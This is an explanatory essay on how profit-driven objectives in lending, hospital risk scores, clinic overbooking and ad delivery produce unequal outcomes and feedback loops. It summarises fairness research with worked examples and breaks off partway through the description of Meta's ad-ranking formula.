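# Efficiency and Profit versus Fairness in Commercial Automated Systems, and the Feedback Loops They Create

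## What commercial systems are built to maximise, and how their decisions return as data

Banks, employers, hospitals, retailers and online platforms use software to make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose application a recruiter reads, what price a customer sees and which advertisement appears. Much of this software relies on machine learning, so its rules come from statistical patterns in past records rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Its developers have to give it an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise. Firms choose quantities that they can count and that affect revenue or cost, such as clicks, repaid loans or filled appointments. These quantities seldom reflect how benefits and mistakes are distributed between racial groups, or between men and women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a University of Zurich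 doctoral thesis, treats as the field's core problem the mismatch between the predictive accuracy and operational efficiency that developers typically optimise for and the fair treatment that society also expects. This description generalises from many documented cases, not from a count of deployed systems, but most of the research starts from it.

Maximising profit or efficiency can produce unequal results even when no one intends them and the predictions are accurate. These results can also persist, because many systems periodically learn from records that their own earlier decisions helped produce. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

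### Where the concern came from

The worry predates modern machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in computer systems: preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which appears only once people use the system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats their paper as the point where the subject became its own academic field. Bank software that imitates the refusals of prejudiced loan officers has preexisting bias. Emergent bias is harder to picture because no inspection of the software before its release would find it. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) reinterpreted emergent bias as a feedback phenomenon, and most current work on the subject follows that reading.

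Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at the hedge fund D.E. Shaw and then in online commerce, brought the argument to general readers in 2016 with *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Scientific American's review says the title refers to models that combine opacity, scale and damage. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, O'Neil saw that model owners in both finance and online retail took profit as proof that a model was right. But profit does not show whether the model misjudged the people it turned away. O'Neil contrasts this with baseball statistics, where every new game shows whether a forecast about a player was any good.

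O'Neil's best-known feedback loop, in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, comes from the criminal courts. A prisoner from a poor neighbourhood gets a high score for the risk of reoffending. In some states the judge then imposes a longer sentence, and the prisoner comes out with worse company and worse job prospects. If he offends again, that counts as another success for the model. O'Neil reasons through each step but does not measure how much the longer sentence adds to the risk. The same structure of argument applies to business, most clearly in lending.

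### From a business goal to a decision

Northgate, an invented firm, makes small loans online. Its owners want profit, but they will not know the profit on a loan until months after the decision, so the firm's data team needs a definite outcome for a model to predict on the day of the application. The team chooses a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid in full within a year and 0 if not.

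Even a seemingly simple label can be defined in more than one way. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness, analyses credit data in which the US Federal Reserve counted people as poor performers if they had fallen 90 days behind on one or more accounts, or had acquired a new collection account or public record item. Someone who missed a small bill during an illness gets the same label as someone who chose to stop paying their mortgage. In other settings the label can measure the wrong thing altogether, as when a hospital system predicts spending instead of illness.

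The team then trains the model on past borrowers, adjusting it until its average error over all of them is as small as possible. A group that makes up only 5% of past borrowers has little weight in that average, so the model can make poor predictions for its members without raising the average much.

Northgate next sets a cut-off for approving loans. Suppose it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $600 on a default, the six-to-one ratio that Barocas and colleagues use for illustration. If an applicant will repay with probability *p*, the loan brings in an expected 100*p* − 600(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%. Northgate approves only applicants above that line. Over the following year it records who repaid and retrains the model on the old and new records. It doesn't learn whether the refused applicants would have repaid, a gap that researchers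 call selective labels.

The team could address fairness at almost any of these steps. It could check whether the label means the same thing for every group, reweight the training records, penalise gaps between groups during training, consider each group's results when setting the cut-off, or compare error rates by group before each new round. The profit calculation requires none of this. Measuring gaps between groups also requires knowing who belongs to each one, and Baumann acknowledges that a firm may have no feasible way to find out.

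### Three measures of fairness on one table

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. Three of them recur throughout the debate over commercial systems.

- Calibration: people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Of those scored at 90%, nine in ten repay, in every group.
- Demographic parity: the firm approves the same share of each group.
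- Equal opportunity: among the people who would repay, the firm approves the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this one, with loans as an example.

Suppose 300 people from each of two groups apply to Northgate, and the model scores each applicant at either 90% or 40%. The table assumes we know what refused applicants would have done, though Northgate has no way of knowing this.

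| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 90% | 240, of whom 216 would repay | 120, of whom 108 would repay |
| Scored 40% | 60, of whom 24 would repay | 180, of whom 72 would repay |
| Would repay, in all | 240 of 300 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Approved (score above 86%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 216 of 240 (90%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |

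The score is perfectly calibrated. In both groups, 90% of applicants with a score of 90% repay, as do 40% of those with a score of 40%. Demographic parity fails because the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Equal opportunity also fails because the lender refuses 40% of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 10% in group A.

Better modelling would narrow these gaps, but only perfect prediction could remove all of them. A calibrated score averages to each group's true repayment rate, so groups with different rates have different average scores. A single cut-off will then usually pass a smaller share of the group with the lower rate, including a smaller share of its good payers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that three conditions can hold together only if the groups have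 equal repayment rates or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that good payers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too.

The reason is algebraic. Let *m* be a group's repayment rate, *y* the average score of its good payers and *x* the average score of its defaulters. Calibration requires *my* + (1 − *m*)*x* = *m*, which rearranges to *x* = (1 − *y*) × *m*/(1 − *m*). If two groups share the same *x* and *y* but have different values of *m*, the equation can hold for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. In the table, good payers have average scores of 85% in group A and 70% in group B, while defaulters average 60% and 45%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even almost meeting the three conditions requires almost equal repayment rates or almost perfect prediction.

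This theorem is about scores, though people sometimes read more into it. Northgate could keep its calibrated score and still reach equal opportunity by treating the two groups differently when it makes decisions. Barocas and colleagues note the usual objection, that the firm would then be openly using group membership.

It would also cost money. Northgate expects to make $30 on each applicant scored at 90% and to lose $320 on each one scored at 40%, so it expects its 360 loans to bring in $10,800. Given these scores, the cheapest way to reach equal opportunity is to refuse 80 of group A's well-scored applicants at random, which leaves $8,400. The cheapest way to reach demographic parity is to refuse 120 of them, which leaves $7,200. Neither option gives anyone in group B a loan they would not otherwise get. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a serious objection to meeting any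 of these measures by whatever means.

Hardt and colleagues have a partial answer. Under their rule, poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, so it has a reason to collect better information about the group it predicts badly. Better information would let Northgate identify more of the 72 good payers whom the model scored at 40%. Whether a real firm would respond by buying better data or by quietly lending less is an empirical question.

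They criticise demographic parity more strongly. A firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice if the firm has little data on one group. Barocas and colleagues describe the later effects in a hiring example, where the carelessly chosen recruits do worse and their group acquires a bad track record. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity, however, uses the label to measure who deserves approval, so if past injustice has shaped the label, it also affects who gets approved.

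Calibration is the fairness measure most compatible with profit, because ordinary training tends to produce it. Training aims at the best possible score, and that score is calibrated for every group. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model, with no fairness step, to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were very nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. So a firm that defends its system by showing that the scores are calibrated has shown little more than competent modelling.

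### Why leaving out race or sex does not equalise the results

In the example, Northgate applied the same score and cut-off to all 600 people without using their group, so deleting a column for race would not have changed the results. The results were still unequal because the score's inputs, which might include income or length of credit history, were distributed differently in the two groups.

When an attribute is removed from a model's inputs, the remaining inputs can still reveal it, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encoding. Barocas and colleagues mention that visits to Pinterest had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals very little, but a browsing history holds hundreds. Suppose that each clue follows a bell curve, that the clues are independent, and that the averages for men and women differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on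 each. With equal numbers of men and women, one clue identifies a person's sex correctly 54% of the time, a hundred clues 84%, and four hundred about 98%. Real clues overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice as clues are added. If sex helps to predict the label, a model without that column can infer it from the other inputs and make much the same decisions.

Answers to a questionnaire can reveal race in the same way. The LSI–R, a form that courts in some American states use to estimate the risk of reoffending, does not ask about race, but it does ask when a prisoner was first involved with the police. O'Neil discusses that question alongside a 2013 study by the New York Civil Liberties Union, which found that black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7% of the city's population but 40.6% of the people police stopped and frisked. More than 90% of those stopped were innocent.

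Removing the attribute can even make things worse. Doctors sometimes have legitimate reasons to vary a medicine by race, when race correlates with an underlying cause. The adjustment that Hardt and colleagues propose for correcting outcomes also needs each person's group as an input, so a firm that has deleted this information can't make the adjustment.

### Five ways a decision returns

All of this describes a single round of lending. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, examined what happens over many rounds. They traced the path from applicant to decision, much as above, and sorted feedback loops into five types according to which part of that path the decision later changes. They checked the scheme against 24 recent papers. Lending can produce all five types at once.

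| Loop | What the decision changes | Example at Northgate | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | A group with many refusals stops applying | Who appears in the data |
| Individual | The person | A refused applicant cannot buy the van she needs for work, and becomes a worse risk | The real differences between groups |
| Feature | The information the model sees about the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, and a default lowers it | How well the inputs reflect the person |
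| Outcome | The result the model is trying to predict | A borrower rated as risky pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely | How well the label reflects the person |
| Model | The records used for retraining | Northgate sees repayment only from people it approved | Who appears in the data |

Retraining creates a feedback loop only when a model's decisions affect the data used to train the next one. If Northgate could learn whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it refused, its data would grow, but its decisions would not influence what the next model learned. Some loops also involve people deliberately reacting to the model. An applicant who opens several credit lines to improve her score changes the model's inputs without becoming any better able to repay.

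Feedback loops have a bad reputation in this literature, but Pagan and colleagues think it is only partly deserved, since engineers build feedback into machines to steady them. To see which way each of the five loops would push, the team simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. A model estimated each user's interest in one item from past clicks, showed the item to users it rated above 50%, and then learned from their responses. The results below come from this simulation, not from a live platform.

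In the sampling run, users who did not get the item left, and the newcomers who replaced them were more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the individual run, each decision slightly changed the user's taste, and the two groups' tastes moved to opposite extremes.

In the feature run, by contrast, the loop removed an initial bias. Both groups were equally interested on average, but the platform's initial data understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As accurate new clicks updated the users' records, the understatement faded, and after 50,000 steps it was practically gone. This happened because the platform kept receiving accurate information about the group it had misjudged, whereas a lender doesn't get such information from people it refuses.

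In the model run, the platform learned only from users to whom it had shown the item. Its errors for the first group vanished quickly, while those for the second group persisted for a long time. They eventually shrank because random noise in the data happened to push a few members of the second group over the cut-off, and the platform learned from them. A firm could gather such data deliberately by approving some people about whom the model is unsure. This practice, known as exploration, costs money in the short run.

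The outcome run is the hardest to audit. Showing the item made a click 20% more likely, and withholding it made a click 20% less likely. The model started out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps it had settled into overstating the first group's interest by roughly 0.2 and understating the second group's by as much. It still predicted clicks well, because its own decisions had helped to cause them. An auditor who compared its predictions with the recorded clicks would have found very little wrong.

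## Hospital software that predicts costs and missed appointments

Two kinds of software in American health care predict accurately but still put Black patients at a disadvantage. The first picks patients for extra care, and its flaw is in the label, the quantity it is trained to predict, which is spending even though the programme is meant for the sick. The second schedules clinic appointments. It predicts whether each patient will turn up, which is what the clinic needs to know, but its flaw is in the next step, where it minimises a total that doesn't account for which patients wait.

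A health system can see what all its insured patients cost and which of its booked patients arrived, regardless of the software's output. Neither prediction therefore has the problem of selective labels, the gap in the records of Northgate, the invented lender.

### How a risk score picks patients for extra care

Many American hospitals run care management programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients get extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses who coordinate their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals limit the number of places and buy software to help choose who gets them. Industry estimates suggest that such software is used to score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

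Outside researchers can rarely see how such a product works, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had one product's inputs, scores and label, and the patients' later health records. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

Each year the software predicts a patient's total medical spending for the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It does not use race. The hospital then ranks patients by predicted spending. Those above the 97th percentile automatically become candidates for enrolment in the programme. For those above the 55th, the software prompts their own doctor to consider the programme and supplies some background from the records.

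Hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but benefit is hard to estimate because nobody sees how the same patient would have done without it. So hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and the developer then uses cost as a proxy for need.

Using cost to stand in for health needs has practical and financial advantages. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says that cost summarizes health needs efficiently and is available in many data sets without any cleaning. Hospitals also have a financial interest in predicting cost. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) describes contracts in which insurers pass some of the financial risk of patients' care to hospitals and doctors, so a hospital that prevents an expensive admission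 can keep part of the saving. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The score was fair as a predictor of costs, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. However, the two groups differed greatly in how sick they were at the same score.

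| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the enrolment threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier clinical research that the difference in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and that the difference in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference.

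Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Comparing patients with the same specific conditions reduced the gap to $1,144. Black patients also received less surgery and specialist care, but had more emergency visits and dialysis.

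Suppose, as a simplification, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly costs, and that a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less in total. A prediction of $8,000 would then be exactly right for a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with 4.9. Better modelling can't remove this gap, because more accurate cost predictions reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

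Obermeyer and colleagues call this label choice bias, which they define as the difference between an ideal prediction of the thing that matters, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of a model trained on a recorded label. To test for it, they take two models trained on different labels, use each to pick out a high-risk group of the same size, and compare the proportion of Black patients in the two groups.

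Simpler checks would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so an auditor checking for demographic parity might have concluded that the score favoured them. Average spending was also higher for Black patients, at $8,442 against $7,540 for white patients. But neither comparison adjusts for illness, and Black patients averaged 1.90 active illnesses to white patients' 1.20.

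The reasons for the lower spending lie largely outside the software. Insured patients can still lack transport, time off work or childcare. Trust also matters. In a trial cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

To estimate how much the bias disadvantaged Black patients, the team simulated a fairer selection. They swapped white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation assumes the hospital already knows how ill each patient will be that year, which real software has to predict, so the 46.5% reported in the paper's abstract is not a forecast of what a better product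 would achieve.

### What changing the label would cost

The team also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race and changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The team trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

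| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost almost doubled the Black share of the top group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, but that seems to overstate the similarity for total cost. The illness model's top group accounted for about a quarter less spending than the cost model's, a difference that a hospital would notice if it cared only about finding its most expensive patients.

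But finding expensive patients saves money only if the programme can reduce their costs. According to evidence the paper cites, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. The column for avoidable costs is therefore the better guide to possible savings. On that measure, the illness model did almost as well as the cost model, at 18.2% against 18.7%. The model trained on avoidable cost did better than both, and its top group was 21.0% Black. Total cost was therefore not the most profitable label on the measure closest to the hospital's financial interest. However, these figures show only where avoidable spending was concentrated, not how much of it a nurse could have prevented.

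An illness label can miss sick patients, because an illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in their review *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, using diabetes as an example. Their label combined a blood test with a question about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease. Using the question alone could have understated the risk in groups with less access to doctors. The count of chronic conditions in the hospital study comes from diagnosis codes, so it could have the same error. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true gap in illness was larger than 26.3%.

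The review accepts the 2019 diagnosis of the problem and agrees that a better label can fix it, but it is much more critical of attempts to equalise decisions directly. In data from a lung cancer screening trial, 74% of Black people, 62% of white people, and about 35% of both Asian and Hispanic people had a risk above 2%, the recommended threshold, where the expected benefits of a scan begin to outweigh its drawbacks. Recommending scans to 62% of every group would require thresholds of about 2.6% for Black people and 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people. Some Black people who would probably benefit from a scan would then miss it, while some Asian and Hispanic people would have scans likely to do them more harm than good.

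That argument applies less directly to care management, where places are limited and admitting one patient means refusing another. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers might reasonably want some parity in rationing scarce resources such as donor kidneys, but say the trade-off should be made openly. A quota would still be a poor way to fix the cost score. If a hospital reserved places for Black patients but still ranked them by predicted spending, it would admit the Black patients with the highest predicted costs, and some of the sickest would still miss out.

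### What doctors and the manufacturer did about it

MarketBeat (2019) reported that Optum, the UnitedHealth Group company that sells the software, acknowledged that the study examined its product. Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading. In the statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company said the cost model was only one of many elements intended for selecting patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

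The hospital's records allow a partial check on that defence. Only 1.3% of the yearly patient records belonged to people who enrolled, well below the 3% whom the score flagged automatically, so human judgement and administrative rules did affect the outcome. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated other ways of filling the same number of places:

- Picking patients at random within each band of the risk score, with the same enrolment rate per band as in reality, gave 18.3%.
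- Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band gave 26.9%.
- Ignoring the commercial score and taking the patients with the worst predicted health overall gave 29.2%.

Doctors therefore moved the figure by 0.9 percentage points, whereas choosing by predicted health within the same bands would have moved it by 8.6. The paper concludes that they corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate their effect, since the 0.9 points could not be statistically distinguished from chance (*p* = 0.83). This was one hospital, and doctors elsewhere may do better, but a manufacturer that relies on doctors to correct its score needs evidence that they correct it.

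The manufacturer was more cooperative in private than its public statement suggests. After the researchers contacted it, it repeated their analysis on its own national records of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the software's cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This reduction was measured on stored records, so it doesn't show what happened to patients in any hospital. The researchers kept working with the company, without pay, to put an improved label into a future version.

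On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that its product Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The model did predict cost well, but the researchers were objecting to its being designed to predict cost.

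Other products had the same fault. An investigation by STAT, a health news site, found that multiple algorithms in hospitals across the country effectively shut low-income Black and Hispanic patients out of services that less sick white patients routinely received (summarised in Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2020).

### Does the cost score feed on itself?

The cost score could create a feedback loop. A patient who gets less care has lower costs, which would reduce the next year's score and keep the patient out of the programme, so the patient would again get less care. In the scheme of Pagan and colleagues, this would be both a feature loop and an outcome loop, since cost is an input to the model as well as its label.

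The hospital study supports most of the individual steps in the loop. It found lower spending on Black patients at the same level of illness, and it confirms that the previous year's costs are among the inputs and that the score influences enrolment. The full loop is an inference, because the last step was not tested. Obermeyer and colleagues did not examine whether exclusion from the programme lowers a patient's recorded costs in later years, or follow the score through successive rounds of retraining.

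The direction of the feedback loop isn't obvious either. Care management increases some kinds of spending and is supposed to prevent others. If the prevented hospital stays would have cost more than the extra appointments, enrolled patients will cost less the following year and their scores will fall. Patients left out will have more emergencies, cost more and rise in the ranking. The loop would then correct the score over time, but only after those patients had become seriously ill.

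The programme was also too small to have created the gap in spending. About 2% of Black patients and 1% of white patients enrolled, so the programme would have needed to change each participant's costs by many tens of thousands of dollars to produce an average difference of $1,801. Researchers had already known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The evidence shows that the score carried an existing inequality into a new decision, which is a serious problem even without a feedback loop.

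A health system could use its existing records to test the missing step, whether exclusion from the programme lowers later spending. Patients just above and just below the 97th percentile are similar, except that those above it automatically become candidates for the programme. If exclusion lowers later spending, the two groups' costs and scores should diverge over the following years.

### Why clinics book two patients into one slot

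Clinics try to predict missed appointments because each one leaves the doctor idle and deprives another patient of a slot they needed. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) describes the usual remedy, overbooking, which airlines also use. The clinic books two patients into the same slot and expects one of them not to come. If both arrive, the clinic runs late and everyone is more stressed.

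Older systems treated all patients as equally likely to attend, while newer ones estimate each patient's probability of attending and then search for the best timetable. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software that learns by trial and error for this problem.

The timetable needs an objective. In the study that brought racial bias in these systems to notice, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, describe the usual one as a weighted sum of three quantities:

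schedule cost = *w* × (all patients' waiting time) + *i* × (doctor's idle time) + *o* × (doctor's overtime)

The weights *w*, *i* and *o* reflect how much importance the clinic gives to each kind of lost minute. The formula adds all patients' waiting time together, so half an hour counts the same whoever waits. A given total also counts the same whether the delays are spread evenly or fall on the same few people.

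### A schedule worked by hand

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. The example gives no figures, so those below are invented. Ann has a 90% chance of attending, Ben 70%, and Carla, Dan and Eve 60% each. Only Carla, Dan and Eve are Black. Anyone who attends is on time, every visit takes exactly 30 minutes, and the clinic sets all three weights to 1.

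If every slot must have at least one patient, the schedule with the lowest expected cost puts Ann at 9:00, Ben at 9:30, Dan and Eve together at 10:00, and Carla at 10:30. The calculation follows.

- Dan and Eve both come with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. One of them then waits 30 minutes, which adds 10.8 expected minutes.
- Carla has to wait only if all three come, with probability 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216. That adds 6.5 minutes of waiting, and because her visit then ends at 11:30, it adds 6.5 minutes of overtime.
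- The clinic expects 3.4 patients, or 102 minutes of work. About 95.5 of those minutes fall before 11:00, which leaves the doctor idle for 24.5 minutes of the two-hour session.

The total is 48.2 minutes. Ann and Ben never wait, so all the expected waiting falls on Carla, Dan and Eve. The calculation did not use race. An absence helps the clinic most in a double-booked slot or the slot just after one, so those are the best slots for unreliable patients, who then have to wait when they do attend.

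Now suppose the clinic swaps Ben and Carla.

| | Cheapest schedule | Ben and Carla swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ann | Ann |
| 9:30 | Ben | Carla |
| 10:00 | Dan and Eve | Dan and Eve |
| 10:30 | Carla | Ben |
| Expected wait per booking, Black patients | 5.8 min | 3.6 min |
| Expected wait per booking, other patients | 0 min | 3.8 min |
| Total waiting | 17.3 min | 18.4 min |
| Idle time | 24.5 min | 25.6 min |
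| Overtime | 6.5 min | 7.6 min |
| Schedule cost | 48.2 min | 51.5 min |

The swap nearly equalises the waits and raises the cost by 6.7%. The increase equals 32.4 minutes multiplied by the difference between the two patients' chances of attending, which here is 0.1. If Ben's chance had been 61%, the swap would have added about 20 seconds. A clinic with thousands of patients has many pairs of people of different races whose chances are this close, and swapping them can share the waiting more evenly with almost no increase in the cost.

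### Keeping the predictions and changing the objective

Samorani and colleagues recommend keeping the attendance predictions but changing the scheduling formula. The new formula counts the waiting time of only the racial group expected to wait longest, instead of all patients' waiting time. In the example, the first schedule would still score 48.2 minutes, because Black patients do all the waiting. The second would fall from 51.5 to 43.9 because Ben's 7.6 minutes no longer count, so software choosing between the two would now pick the second.

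The team tested this on records from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show rate. The records covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's news report *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. With the standard objective, Black patients waited about 30% longer than others. Shanklin and colleagues describe how four alternatives compared.

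| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Schedule cost compared with the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same attendance probability | None | 14% worse |
| Predict without socioeconomic data | 10% | 4% worse |
| Count the waiting of the group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% worse |
| Count the waiting of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% worse |

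These figures come from experiments with schedules built from the clinic's data, so they don't show how long patients waited after the clinic changed its methods. The INFORMS press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) obscures this distinction by saying that studies show Black patients can face waits 30% longer at doctors' offices. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the 30% figure, which could be quite different at a clinic with other patients or other weights.

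On both counts, removing socioeconomic data from the predictions did worse than changing the objective. The software lost useful information about who would attend, and it could still use each patient's record of missed visits, which correlates with race. The last method in the table, which doesn't use race, left a gap of 8%. The software needed data on each patient's racial group to remove the gap without losing much efficiency.

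Shanklin and colleagues think designers overlook the objective because it is trivial in many systems, such as hiring software that simply takes the candidates with the highest scores. They suggest changing the objective if the predictions are accurate and working on the predictions if they aren't. This rule suits appointment scheduling but would mislead a hospital using the cost score. That score also made accurate predictions, but they were predictions of cost, and no new way of ranking patients by expected spending would have identified the sickest. Before applying the rule, a hospital has to check whether the label measures what the hospital cares about.

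The researchers defend the new schedule by pointing to the reasons patients miss visits. Black patients in the United States are more likely to be poor, and poor patients more often lack reliable transport or a job they can leave for an appointment. The researchers argue that giving Black patients the worst slots penalises them for disadvantages that past discrimination helped create. But the schedule may still be unfair to Ben, who may also be poor. The objective protects a group's average wait, so it can move a delay from a well-off Black patient to a poor white one. Counting the waits of the worst-placed individuals would address that objection better, but it is the less efficient method in the table.

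The race-aware method raised the weighted total of patients' waiting and the doctor's idle time and overtime only slightly, by about 1% in this clinic. Most clinics could probably accept that increase if they wanted to. The standard schedule already has the lowest possible total, so any cut in one group's waiting must be offset, after weighting, by at least as much waiting for other patients or idle time or overtime for the doctor. The method therefore can't literally benefit everyone, although Harris, one of the researchers, called it "a rare win-win-win situation" in the INFORMS release.

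It is unclear whether clinics will want to use the race-aware method. Samorani told Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) that the law allowed clinics to use any characteristic, including protected ones, to predict no-shows, and that health care was "quite unregulated" in this respect compared with lending or hiring. If so, the law allowed clinics to use the method but did not push them to. In an interview for Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Harris expected some patients to question the need for a change and others to take offence that the bias had occurred. Harris also said that a clinic could apply the same method to sex or any other characteristic, once it had checked its own waiting times for gaps between groups.

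### Do long waits cause missed visits?

If long waits discourage patients from returning, overbooking can help cause the no-shows it is meant to offset. A patient with a poor attendance record gets a double-booked slot, waits a long time, and decides that the next appointment isn't worth the trouble. The clinic records another no-show and lowers its estimate of how likely that patient is to attend. The prediction remains accurate, much as in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, where a platform's choices helped cause the clicks it predicted.

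In an early abstract, *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani raised this only as a possibility. Shanklin and colleagues call it a feedback loop, in which patients who arrive late or not at all find care increasingly hard to get, or stop wanting it. They cite other scholars' work on how bad experiences drive Black patients away from medicine, but they don't measure how a long wait affects the next visit.

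*Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* used appointment data on 42,795 patients at the SickKids children's hospital from 2018 to 2021 to study missed appointments and waits of more than an hour. Both varied with the time of the appointment and with family circumstances such as income. These results fit the loop, but they fit another explanation equally well. Low income could make families more likely both to miss visits and to wait, without the waiting causing the absences.

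To separate the two, a researcher would have to follow the same patients from one visit to the next. Overbooking provides a good natural experiment because Dan waits only if Eve also turns up and the doctor sees her first, which has little to do with Dan. A clinic could compare how often patients in his position came back after a long wait with how often they came back after no wait.

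## Facebook's delivery of job and housing advertisements

Advertising software affects people earlier than a credit model or a clinic timetable does, because it determines who hears about a job or a flat. Someone who never applies because they didn't see the advertisement has no refusal to contest. Researchers know most about Facebook, where an ad's audience is chosen in two stages. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see the ad. In delivery, software run by Facebook's owner, Meta, picks which of those people see it.

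Early criticism focused on how advertisers could target ads. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) recount in *Discrimination through optimization* that in 2016 ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook later agreed, in a lawsuit settlement, to remove age, gender and some location options from housing, job and credit ads. Delivery has been harder to fix because an ad can reach a skewed audience even when the advertiser has excluded nobody.

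### How an ad wins a place on the screen

Whenever there is room to show a user an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose targeting includes that user. The advertiser usually just sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks, and Meta bids on its behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

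total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

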